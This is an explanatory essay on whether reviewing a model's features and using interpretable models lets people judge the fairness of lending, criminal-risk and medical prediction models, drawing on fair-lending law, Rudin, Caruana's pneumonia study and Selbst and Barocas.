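# Explanations and fairness: can people check that a model decides on reasonable grounds?

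## What it means to check a model's features

Lenders have used statistical models for decades to decide who gets credit, and employers and courts also use them. These models use facts about a person to predict, for example, the chance that the person will not repay a loan. One proposal for keeping the models fair is to have people look at the facts a model uses and judge whether they are a reasonable basis for the decision. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about how well this can work.

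Suppose a lender's model refuses a woman a car loan. She may ask three separate questions: what information the model used, why that information predicts repayment, and whether it is acceptable to use it at all. Perhaps the model counted the months she has lived at her current address, and people who have just moved do default more often. She could accept both points and still object to being refused a loan because she moved house.

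### One loan decision, feature by feature

Let the lender's model be a simple scorecard, with invented numbers:

score = 500 + 2 × (yearly income in thousands of dollars) − 30 × (late payments in the past two years) + 1 × (months at current address)

The lender approves anyone who scores 560 or more. The applicant earns $40,000, has one late payment and has lived at her address for six months, so she scores 500 + 80 − 30 + 6 = 556 and is turned down. After four more months at the same address, she would have scored 560 and been approved.

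Income, late payments and months at the address are the model's *features*, the information it uses to produce its output. A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex or age, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. In US lending, the main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all three. The scorecard uses none of these traits. But if young people move more often than older people, months at the address carries some information about age. That makes it a *proxy*, a feature that is not a protected characteristic but is informative about one. Proxies vary in strength. Income is a weak proxy for sex wherever men earn more on average than women, and most facts about a person's circumstances are proxies for some protected characteristic to some degree.

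The scorecard is an *interpretable model*, one simple enough that a person can read its actual decision rule. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025), places linear models like this one among the most interpretable, together with rule sets and decision trees. The size and sign of each weight give the strength and direction of a feature's influence. For example, one more late payment lowers any applicant's score by thirty points. But Mumuni and Mumuni also point out that when features are correlated, a weight alone is not enough to tell what its feature contributes. If people with high incomes also move less often, the points for months at the address may partly reflect income's link to repayment.

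If the lender replaces the scorecard with a neural network that has hundreds of features, nobody can read a rule off its millions of internal values. The lender can still run a separate method on the finished network to get a *post-hoc explanation* of its decisions, such as a list of features with a number for the influence of each. The explanation can be global, about how the network treats applicants in general, or local, about this one refusal. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, warn that a local explanation holds only for the decision at hand. An account of why the network refused this applicant may be wrong about her neighbour, who earns twice as much, and it is no evidence that the network as a whole is acceptable.

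*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation describes what the model does. If an explanation gives the late payment as the deciding reason, but the network would have refused the applicant even with a clean record, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. This is hardly a problem with the scorecard, because the reader has the rule itself.

In a *feature review*, people inspect a model's features and their effects to judge whether they are a reasonable basis for the decision. US lenders already do a version of this. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, outside vendors and regulators about how lenders test for discrimination. One vendor said that most firms start with a "qualitative variable review", in which staff look for protected characteristics among the features and ask whether the rest are "intuitively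 related to credit worthiness". Staff then check whether any feature correlates highly with a protected characteristic. According to a former regulator, lenders often keep green, yellow and red lists of features. Red features are not allowed in a model, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear and defensible relationship to credit. Late payments would presumably be green, while months at an address could well be yellow.

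A reviewer might look for an intuitive link between a feature and repayment, but people may also object that it is private or outside a person's control. *Human Perceptions of Fairness* illustrates these objections with questions about juvenile drug use and a mother's arrests.

Both questions come from COMPAS, a tool for scoring a defendant's risk of reoffending that *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) examines. Even a perfectly faithful description of the rule does not by itself justify it.

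### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

Discrimination law separates two complaints that the applicant might bring. *Unequal treatment*, which lawyers call disparate treatment, means using a protected characteristic in the decision, as when the lender takes ten points off every woman's score. *Unequal impact*, or disparate impact, comes from a neutral rule that disadvantages one group more than others. The scorecard has no entry for age, but it gives points for months at an address, so if young people move more often, they will be refused more loans. According to Black and colleagues, the law lets a lender keep such a rule if business necessity justifies it.

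The lenders interviewed review features mainly to guard against unequal treatment, and they look for obvious proxies as well as protected characteristics. Proxies are hard to assign to either of the two complaints, because the law on unequal treatment emphasizes intent. One lender might add the number of months at an address to keep young people out, while another might add it because it predicts repayment, with no thought of age, and the two scorecards could be identical.

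The legal standing of unequal impact in lending is disputed in the United States. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer finance, issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from the regulation under ECOA. Under the new rule, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. The law firm bulletin *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, from Husch Blackwell, gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date. Black and colleagues say that courts have consistently read the Act the other way, and they think the rule changes the agency's position without settling what the statute means.

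### Outcome tests and the approval ratio

An *outcome test* compares a model's decisions or errors across groups without looking inside the model. The tester needs the decisions and each applicant's group, but the group can be hard to find out. Lenders are wary of collecting data on race, so many estimate it from surnames and places of residence, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. One vendor told Black and colleagues that the method is "not perfect" but that the industry can agree on it.

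The simplest outcome test is the *approval ratio*:

approval ratio = (approval rate of the worse-off group) ÷ (approval rate of the better-off group)

Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for car loans, and the lender approves 300 of the men and 135 of the women. The approval rates are 60% and 45%, so the approval ratio is 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. Lenders call a similar figure the adverse impact ratio. The newsletter Open Banker defines it as the protected group's approval rate divided by a comparison group's rate, so it exceeds 1 when the protected group does better.

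A common rule of thumb, the *four-fifths rule*, sets the threshold at a ratio of 0.8. US agencies wrote it in 1978 for hiring, not lending. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate will generally count as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, 2024), so the lender's ratio of 0.75 would fail. But a difference may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied and the lender had approved 12 men and 9 women, the ratio would still be 0.75, but three decisions would account for the whole gap. The agencies may also treat a ratio above 0.8 as adverse impact if the difference is statistically significant and matters in practice. For example, a lender that approves 60% of 10,000 men and 54% of 10,000 women passes the rule with a ratio of 0.9, but chance is very unlikely to produce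 that gap.

The ratio also depends on whether it compares approvals or refusals. If one group is approved 95% of the time and another 85%, the ratio of approval rates is about 0.89, which passes comfortably, even though the second group is refused three times as often.

The rule's official status changed in December 2026, when the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding the guidelines, as SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) reported. Liability for unequal impact in employment rests on a statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which the rescission does not change, as National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) explained when the agency announced its plan. Lenders have had no equally definite number. Black and colleagues found that the size of disparity that triggers further analysis varies from firm to firm, and their interviewees attributed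 this partly to a lack of clear guidance from regulators on how to test.

Other outcome tests compare a model's errors across groups. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue that fair lending has focused too narrowly on approval rates and interest rates, and should also compare how accurately a model identifies creditworthy applicants in each group. Suppose a lender approves 80% of the men who would have repaid and 60% of the women who would have repaid. The approval ratio cannot isolate that gap because it also counts applicants who would not have repaid. The gap is hard to measure in practice because a lender never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate this.

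A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues about another check. The institution compares the model's predicted default rates for each group with that group's historical rates, and it considers the fair lending risk low if the model does not make the disparity worse. A model with an approval ratio of 0.75 could pass this test if the historical disparity was just as large.

### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

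An outcome test and a feature review can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a lender sets a lower pass mark for women so that both sexes have the same approval rate. Its approval ratio is 1, but it treats applicants unequally by sex. Another lender uses only income and past payments, which few reviewers would object to, but its approval ratio is 0.75.

Distributive fairness is the fairness of outcomes, and procedural fairness is the fairness of how decisions are made. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) defines them so that each can be judged independently of the other. The choice of features is part of the procedure, so reviewing features mainly checks procedural fairness. In the paper's hiring example, an employer may violate procedural fairness if changing an applicant's race would change the decision. On a stricter standard in the same example,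 using race as an input is enough, even if it never changes a decision.

Interest in fair procedures is older than machine learning. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) traces it to social science and law, particularly research by Thibaut and Walker. People judge institutions partly by their processes, and they accept an unfavourable decision more readily when they believe the process was fair. Researchers have replicated this finding in legal, medical and economic settings. But the finding is about what people believe, and a refused applicant can be content with a procedure that was in fact unfair.

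*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) criticizes machine learning research for concentrating mostly on outcomes, and formally defines procedural fairness for individuals and for groups. Its measure for groups uses feature attribution, a type of explanation that assigns each feature a share in the model's output, to capture how the model reaches its decisions. The faithfulness of the attributions therefore limits how good the measure can be.

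Some lawyers and computer scientists find this usage too narrow. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) reports an objection by Xiang and Raji, who hold that procedural justice in the legal sense concerns the system around an algorithm, how people use it, and the laws that guide the decision-maker. Feature review covers only the part of the procedure inside the model. For the refused applicant, the rest would presumably include whether she got reasons and whether anyone at the lender could reconsider.

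### Who does the checking

Four kinds of people might review the features, and they have different things in front of them.

The *developer* has the model, the training data and the code. According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, developers tend to ask whether the system works as intended, whether its decisions seem sensible and whether it complies with equality law. In lending, however, developers often cannot see applicants' race or ethnicity. Many firms keep that data for a separate compliance team, partly so that nobody puts it into a model. One engineer told Black and colleagues that developers might learn that a model had to change without seeing the analysis that showed why. Without the data, developers can judge whether a feature makes sense but not how strongly it correlates with race among the lender's own applicants.

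An *outside auditor* comes from outside the team that built the model and, ideally, from outside the firm. In US lending, the main example is government examiners, who can inspect lenders routinely, whether or not they suspect discrimination. Firms also hire vendors to run tests. Auditors may look at features, outcomes or both, depending on their access.

The *official using the model* is someone such as a loan officer looking at an applicant's score, or a judge reading a defendant's risk score before a hearing. Officials see one case at a time. A global account of the model may help them decide how much weight to give its scores in general, but in each case they need a way to tell whether that person's score rests on something irrelevant or mistaken.

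The person affected usually sees the least. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that such a person wants to know "Am I being treated fairly?" and what to do differently next time. The scorecard clearly shows the applicant what to do, which is to wait four months. It helps much less with judging fairness, because that requires knowing how the lender treats other people, and an explanation of one refusal contains nothing about them.

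The question is whether people who see which features a model uses, and how each affects the output, can tell if the model decides on reasonable grounds. Formal results concern what a list of features could reveal even to an ideal reviewer. Computational tests measure whether post-hoc explanations are faithful enough to review. Surveys record which features people consider fair to use, and experiments measure whether reviewers with an explanation catch a bad model more often than reviewers without one. The record of lenders, courts and public bodies that already have to give reasons is also evidence. Language models take text as input rather than a table of named facts, so researchers look for *internal features*, which are patterns inside the neural network that they identify and name only after training.

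## The argument for readable models and human review

Laid out in steps, the argument for feature review runs as follows:

1. The data a model learns from carry past injustice and plain accidents. If a lender once recorded late payments more strictly in one neighbourhood than in another, people from the stricter neighbourhood look like worse borrowers.
2. Accuracy on held-out data, the records that developers set aside to test a finished model, does not reveal this. The same lender made those records in the same way.
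3. People have background knowledge that the model lacks. Someone at the lender may remember how the branches used to keep their books.
4. People can apply that knowledge only to a rule they can read.
5. So auditing a model for fairness requires an interpretable model and a feature review.

An example from employment law shows what a readable rule makes possible. Pauline Kim's *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) cites a study in which employees who had installed a new web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the preinstalled one. Nobody knows why. An unobserved trait may lead people both to change browsers and to stay, or the link may be a coincidence. If people can see that an employer's model favours applicants for their choice of browser, "it is at least possible to have a conversation" about whether this is acceptable. Kim thinks this conversation is impossible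 with a *black box*, a model whose workings are secret or too complicated to follow. Her claim is modest, since people who have the conversation may still disagree.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large US project from the mid-1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk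 of dying from pneumonia.

Doctors consider pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk, but in the records these patients did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked so well. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that they also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that decided whom to admit using the rule that asthma lowers risk would have sent these patients home, without the care that had kept their death rate low.

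The researchers caught the problem because they could read the rule. They were sure the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still didn't use the networks on real patients, because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The project used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix it by changing one weight.

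Testing for accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so a model that called them low-risk was correct.

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom died. They trained an *additive model* on 9,847 patients and tested it on the other 4,352. An additive model gives each feature its own term and adds the terms up:

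log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + … + terms for a few pairs of features

Each f is a curve that the training method fits to the data, and a reviewer can look at the curves one at a time. The age curve is about −0.25 for patients under 50 and about +0.35 for those 85 and over. If a patient's risk would otherwise be 10%, the first value lowers it to about 8% and the second raises it to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1, which raises the same patient's risk from 10% to at least 23%. The model has 56 terms, one for each of 46 features and ten for pairs of features.

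The asthma term again lowered the risk. An expert can delete that term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model. The researchers also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the risk, and they suspect that earlier and more aggressive care explains this too. The heart-rate curve showed that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had coded every normal value as zero.

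The readable model was also the most accurate in the comparison, with an AUC of 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison did not include a new neural network, but the old ones had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put them roughly level with the readable model.

The case is strong evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous fault that accuracy tests miss, but weaker evidence that reviewers can reliably tell which patterns are faults. A reviewer with some imagination could think of a plausible explanation for most bumps in most curves. The age curve, for example, jumps at 67 and again at 86. The researchers suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and that the second may come from doctors treating the very old differently or may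 be an artefact of the model. They also say that the curves show correlations, and that a curve can change if someone adds or removes another feature and retrains the model.

A readable model can also be too large for people to check in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second model of the same type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms, so they examined only the six largest terms for each of three patients. A fault like the asthma rule could easily be among the thousands of terms they didn't examine.

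Reviewers also need to know what the model is for. Caruana points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022) that the unrepaired pneumonia model works well for a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under the usual care. It needs repair only when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### Explaining a black box or replacing it

A firm with an unreadable model can keep it and add a post-hoc explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues against this where mistakes are serious. The explanations Rudin criticizes are simpler models that imitate the black box. Such a model cannot match the black box everywhere, because then nobody would need the black box. If the two agree in 90% of cases, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a person who receives an explanation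 does not know whether theirs is correct.

An explanation can match all of a model's predictions and still misrepresent how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model built to imitate it might use race, reproduce most of its predictions, and yield the explanation "you will be arrested because you are black", although the original never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a model that included race to defendants' COMPAS risk scores and concluded that the scores depended on race. This objection concerns only how COMPAS reaches its scores. An outcome test is needed to check whether its errors fall more heavily on black defendants.

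Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong" holds for explanatory models meant to imitate every output of the original model. It is less convincing for partial explanations, because a statement such as "Late payments lower your score" can be true even though it leaves out much of a lender's model.

The lawyers Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, share Rudin's view and call these explanations "insincere-by-design". They answer Gillian Hadfield's objection that a bank need not give its actual reason for refusing a loan, as long as it gives a legitimate one that fits the facts, such as a low income. They imagine a judge who sentences black defendants more harshly out of racism, citing a lack of remorse each time, but never for white defendants. Each stated reason is acceptable, so anyone who reviews the cases one by one will miss the discrimination.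 This is a serious problem for feature review, because reviewers need to see the features that actually drive the decisions.

Rudin's alternative is to build a readable model from the start, and the main example is a list of rules for predicting arrest:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
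3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list in data from Broward County, Florida, in under a minute. CORELS looks for the list that minimizes the share of people misclassified plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, another rule is worth including only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The list's rates of true and false positives are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 items of information about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of those items, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. A judge can also see at once that the list leaves out the seriousness of the current crime. COMPAS leaves it out too, according to Rudin, but many judges may not know this.

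### A feature review of the rule list

A reviewer can check the whole list by hand in a few minutes. For a 19-year-old with no prior offences, sex alone decides the outcome, because the list predicts an arrest for a man and no arrest for a woman. A 40-year-old with three prior offences gets a better prediction than a 19-year-old man with none. A woman of 20 with three prior offences matches none of the first three rules, so the list predicts no arrest, but the prediction changes to an arrest when she turns 21, which the designers may not have intended.

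The reviewer can find all this easily, but deciding what to do about it is much harder. Sex is a protected characteristic, and many people would object to detaining a man under a rule that would not detain a woman with the same record. Others would keep the rule. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which using sex or race improved predictions for women and black people. If women are arrested less often than men of the same age and record, a list that ignores sex may overstate women's risk. Rudin describes sex as optional, so the reviewer could ask for a version without it. But that version would have to apply the same rule to young women and young men, and the reviewer would need to know which of them it gets wrong.

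The dispute over age is similar. Every adult was once 18, so the rule does not single out a permanent group, but a young man can do nothing about his age, and many people see youth as a reason for leniency. Prior offences look like the safest feature because they concern what a person has done, but they also depend on where the police patrol and whom they stop, and Rudin says they are correlated with race in every dataset the research group has. The list cannot settle these disputes, because it records only which facts go together with arrest, and Rudin is clear that it does not show what causes it. Reading the rule gives people something definite to argue about, but the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas object that people can understand a rule without having a reason to accept it.

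### What reading adds to an outcome test

Auditors can detect discrimination without a readable model, so the argument's conclusion that fairness auditing *requires* one is false as a claim about detection. An auditor can compute the approval ratio without knowing which features the model uses, and can also submit the same application twice with only the sex changed. Cen and Alur, in *AI Auditing and the Access Question*, trace this second method to studies of human employers. In a study published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent invented résumés to real employers without needing to know how any of them made decisions. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names. Models are easier to test than people because querying a model takes little effort, and a person who knows about the audit can behave differently during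 it. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argue that algorithms, with suitable safeguards, can make discrimination easier to detect than it is in human decisions.

Outcome tests have formal limits, and reading a model can provide information that even a successful test does not. Cen and Alur accept that audits without a view inside the model may not provide what someone needs for legal recourse, and they cite Casper and colleagues' argument that such audits cannot suggest remedies. For example, a lender's approval ratio of 0.75 does not show whether income, late payments or months at an address produced the gap. A readable scorecard does, so the lender can try a different weight.

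Reading a model shows which feature carries a disparity, but the disparity may originate elsewhere. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, writes that the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes and not in the code. The pneumonia model contained no information about intensive care, so somebody had to know how hospitals treated asthma to explain the asthma pattern. Removing asthma from the data and retraining may not fix the problem, because the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease may take over part of the same pattern.

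The clearest advantage of reading a model is that it can expose problems in groups that nobody thought to test. An auditor who compares men with women will not notice errors in the model's predictions for people with chest pain. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 talk, Caruana says the researchers believe the 1990s neural network had learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk, but that they recognized this pattern only when they saw the modern additive model. The readable rules from the 1990s did not include the pattern. Reviewers therefore have to read the model that will make the decisions, not just another model trained on the same data.

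An outcome test can also fail because the recorded outcomes are misleading. Predicted and actual deaths among the asthma patients would probably have matched, so the model would have passed. Only a person who saw the asthma term and knew about intensive care could have found the fault. Discrimination can go undetected in the same way, for instance when a model predicts arrests accurately because the police keep returning to the same streets.

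Under Kim's proposal for employment law, outcome tests would determine whether an employer has to justify a model, and being able to read the model would help the employer do so. Employers would keep data on race and sex to test their models, and a worker could bring a claim by showing that a model disadvantages a protected group. The employer would then have to justify the model with more than a correlation with job performance. This would be a problem for an employer with an unreadable model, who could not say what it measures or why that matters for the job. An employer whose whole selection process disadvantaged no group would have a complete defence, even if nobody could read the model. *Governing Algorithmic Discrimination* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarizes Kim's more recent work as calling for anti-discrimination law to be combined with broader regulatory oversight of algorithms.

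Researchers often make larger claims than this. Deck and colleagues started with 1,003 records, narrowed them to 122 articles and followed citations to reach a total of 175. They sorted what these articles say about explanations and fairness into seven recurring claims:

- Explanations help achieve fairness in some general sense.
- They let people report on whether a model meets a formal standard of fairness.
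- They let people trace the sources of unfairness.
- They let people reduce it.
- They inform human judgments of fairness.
- They improve people's perceptions of fairness.
- They let people build their own ideas of fairness into a model.

The survey finds many of these claims vague because they do not say which kind of fairness they mean, who benefits or how the explanation is supposed to help. One article calls understanding a system "a precondition for ensuring" its fairness. Deck and colleagues answer that people can check error rates for each group without any explanation, and that a perfectly transparent model can still be unfair. They also find that many articles treat any use of a protected characteristic as unfair without giving a moral reason, and that some expect more from explanation methods than the methods can deliver.

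The numbered argument has the same weakness, since "fairness" in its conclusion could mean several things. The conclusion is plausible if "fairness" means procedural fairness, because somebody has to see the features to judge them, but it is wrong if "fairness" means equal approval rates.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must make more mistakes than black boxes, at least when the data are tables of meaningful facts such as income or prior offences. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading the results and correcting the data. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered a readable additive model instead,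 and reports that readable models did as well as the black boxes.

Rudin also offers a general reason to expect this. When data are limited, many different models fit them almost equally well. Statisticians call this collection of models a *Rashomon set*. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can read. The argument justifies searching for such a model but doesn't guarantee success, and Rudin acknowledges that the search can be computationally very hard.

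Babic and Cohen counter this with a mathematical argument by Dziugaite and colleagues. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can match the best model overall but not beat it. This does not contradict Rudin, because the loss of accuracy could be zero, depending on the task. With images or genetic data, a model may have millions of inputs that mean nothing to a person individually, and Babic and Cohen think readable models will often be less accurate for such data. Rudin is more hopeful, even about images, and describes neural networks that classify birds by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples and are about as accurate as the networks they were built from.

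The pneumonia data fit both positions. Logistic regression performed far worse than the neural networks on one dataset, but a better kind of readable model performed about as well as them on the other. The case also raises doubt about how researchers measure the accuracy lost by using a readable model. Redrawing the asthma curve would probably lower the model's score on held-out patients, because they all had the usual care, but it would make the model safer for deciding whom to admit.

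Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version of the rule would require organizations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Rudin expects resistance from companies, which can charge for a secret model with 130 inputs but would struggle to charge for a list of three rules.

Babic and Cohen accept that readable models can be less accurate, and would decide case by case whether readability justifies the loss. They oppose a general ban on black boxes because it would hold back innovation while people are still learning which models work best. Their default is a readable model, and anyone who wants an opaque one should have to show evidence that it suits the task better. For some decisions, such as allocating donor organs, they would accept a readable model that everyone agrees is less accurate.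 A patient who is refused a transplant may want to know whether age, smoking or income counted against them, and may want to appeal. Rudin's rule would not cover that case, since it applies only where the readable model is just as good. Under Babic and Cohen's approach, some organs would go to patients who benefit less from them.

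## When an explanation justifies a decision

Suppose a hospital uses a readable rule to refuse a patient a transplant, and the patient learns that smoking counted against them. They may accept that the rule works this way and still want to know why smoking should count. A *justification* is a reason why a decision rule is acceptable, and a description of the rule does not provide one. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that most laws and technical methods for explaining models only describe the rule. People then use intuition to decide whether the rule is acceptable, usually without noticing that they are doing so.

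### Inscrutable and nonintuitive models

Selbst and Barocas call a model *inscrutable* if its rules are so numerous, complex and dependent on one another that nobody can follow them. To follow a model by their standard, a person only has to be able to work out in their head how a change in the inputs would change the output. This is easiest when the model has few features and each one moves the score steadily in one direction, without sudden jumps. The car-loan scorecard meets this standard because one more month at an address always adds one point.

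A model is *nonintuitive* if people can see which facts it relies on but cannot make sense of why those facts predict the outcome. For example, the legal scholar Paul Ohm, whom Selbst and Barocas quote, expects marketers to use the fruit people eat for breakfast to decide which shoes to advertise to them. The asthma rule, by contrast, was surprising but made sense to anyone who knew about the intensive care.

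Selbst and Barocas cite a real credit-scoring system from around 1980 as an example of complexity, but it also shows that people can read a rule and still not understand the reason for it. The system gave 39 points to applicants who had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 to those who had lived there between six months and about a year and a half, and 27 to those who had lived there up to about three and a half years. Applicants did not reach 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Anyone can read these numbers off a table, but it is hard to say why a person who moved in last month should be a better risk than one who moved in two years ago.

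Selbst and Barocas think such puzzles would remain even if models relied on causes instead of "mere correlation", as critics often want. In their view, the causes of human behaviour can be just as strange. Mood, sleep and food all affect what people do. A careful experiment might show that one of them affects whether people pay their bills on time, and a reviewer could still have no idea whether a lender should use it.

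### How intuition fills the gap

A reviewer who has read a model knows its rules. To judge them, the reviewer also has to know why the model has those rules, and Selbst and Barocas say that reviewers normally answer this by intuition. The reviewer sees a feature, remembers something about the world that would explain why the model uses it, and approves or rejects the feature on that basis.

Marco Ribeiro and colleagues applied a post-hoc explanation method to a neural network that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and found that the network relied mainly on whether there was snow in the background. The example is convincing because everybody recognizes snow, knows that it is not part of a wolf, and can imagine why it appears in the pictures, since photographers probably find wolves in snowy places. A reviewer needs no special training to conclude that the network is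 faulty.

Selbst and Barocas then change the pneumonia case so that the model ties the risk of death to skin cancer instead of asthma. Asthma affects breathing, so doctors could see at once that it mattered and that the model had the direction wrong. They would have no such starting point with skin cancer. The pattern might be an accident of the data or a real fact about patients that nobody has noticed. Selbst and Barocas think not even a specialist could fit it into an intuitive story.

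Cases like this are common because people use machine learning partly to find patterns they would not have thought of themselves. People can use intuition to pick out features that are obviously sensible or obviously wrong, but it helps much less with features that are merely odd.

### Two default rules for odd features

A reviewer who cannot explain a feature still has to decide whether to keep it. One option is to keep the feature unless it looks wrong. Selbst and Barocas find this default in the technical work on asthma and on wolves, where people read a model to catch its mistakes and leave the rest alone. The other option, which they find in legal proposals by Kim and by Grimmelmann and Westreich, is to discard the feature unless somebody can offer a story that explains it.

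Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, present their proposal as a court ruling in an invented city of talking animals. The police department keeps thousands of facts on each of its officers, from credit scores to favourite songs. An official deletes species and other protected characteristics from the files and uses the rest to build a model that predicts how well an applicant will perform after five years. For applicants who otherwise resemble this official, preferring a particular song adds 1.8 points to the prediction. The predictions correlate with performance. But the department used to hire carnivores and herbivores in proportion to their numbers, and with the model it hires carnivores almost exclusively, for reasons nobody can explain.

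According to the court, the facts in the files may reflect abilities that matter for police work and happen to be more common among carnivores. Or the model may be inferring each applicant's species from facts such as home address, and predicting performance only because carnivores have higher ratings on average, perhaps because of past discrimination. The court puts the burden of proof on the department, which built the model and has all the data. The department must show why the model predicts performance, not just that it does. It could, for example, produce validated evidence that fast songs make officers want to exercise, and that fitter officers catch more criminals. The desire to exercise would then be the hidden link between the song and the job, and would have nothing to do with species.

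Selbst and Barocas reply that the hidden link may exist even if nobody can name it. Some unknown trait might affect both musical taste and performance in police work. If so, a court that treats every unexplained feature as a proxy for group membership would reject a model that is strange but legitimate.

Each default risks a different error. A reviewer who keeps every feature that does not look wrong will keep features that work in objectionable ways nobody has spotted. The favourite song would stay in the police model because nothing about it looks suspicious, and rejected herbivores would be harmed. If the reviewer instead discards every feature that lacks an explanation, sound features will be lost and the employer's predictions will get worse.

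Discarding sound features can also hurt the group that the rule is meant to protect. Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data to predict who will fail to repay, though no one can explain why the data are predictive. Journalists discover that the model puts black applicants at a disadvantage, and some of those applicants sue. The lender's engineer can tell the court only that the data are correlated with repayment, so under the stricter default the lender loses. But the engineer's team might have tested the model without the social media data and found that the racial gap was wider, in which case banning the data would make things worse for black applicants.

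The two defaults are closer in practice than they seem, because both legal proposals apply only when a model disadvantages a protected group. An employer whose model hires all groups at similar rates would not have to explain why it considers applicants' taste in music. When a model does disadvantage a group, it seems fair to put the burden on the employer, who can run tests that applicants cannot, but this works only if the employer has to provide more than a fluent explanation.

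### Why an easy story is weak evidence

While writing about the wolves, Selbst and Barocas both remembered the finding about snow but disagreed about which animal had been standing in it, and they had to look it up. Both versions had seemed natural, and they conclude that the story would have been just as compelling if the error had been the other way round.

The same thing happens with the car-loan scorecard, which gives points for months at an address. The obvious explanation is that people who stay in one place have stable lives and pay their debts. But the system from around 1980 gave new arrivals more points than people who had been at their address for several years, and that is not hard to explain either. Perhaps people who have just moved have recently satisfied a landlord or mortgage lender that they can pay. If people can explain a pattern and its opposite equally well, their explanation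 is hardly evidence for either.

A story may add little evidence that a pattern is real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model contains 200 patterns, 100 of them real and 100 accidents of the data. Reviewers can think of a story for 90 of the real patterns and 80 of the accidents. A pattern with a story then has a 53% chance of being real (90 in 170), barely better than the 50% they started with. Of the 30 patterns without a story, 10 are real, or 33%. In this example, the lack of a story changes the probability more than a story does, which favours the stricter default.

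The result changes if the patterns are odd, which is the situation that worries Selbst and Barocas. Suppose reviewers can think of a story for only 30 of the real patterns and 20 of the accidents. Of the 150 patterns that remain, 70 are real, or 47%, so the lack of a story is now almost no evidence that a pattern is an accident.

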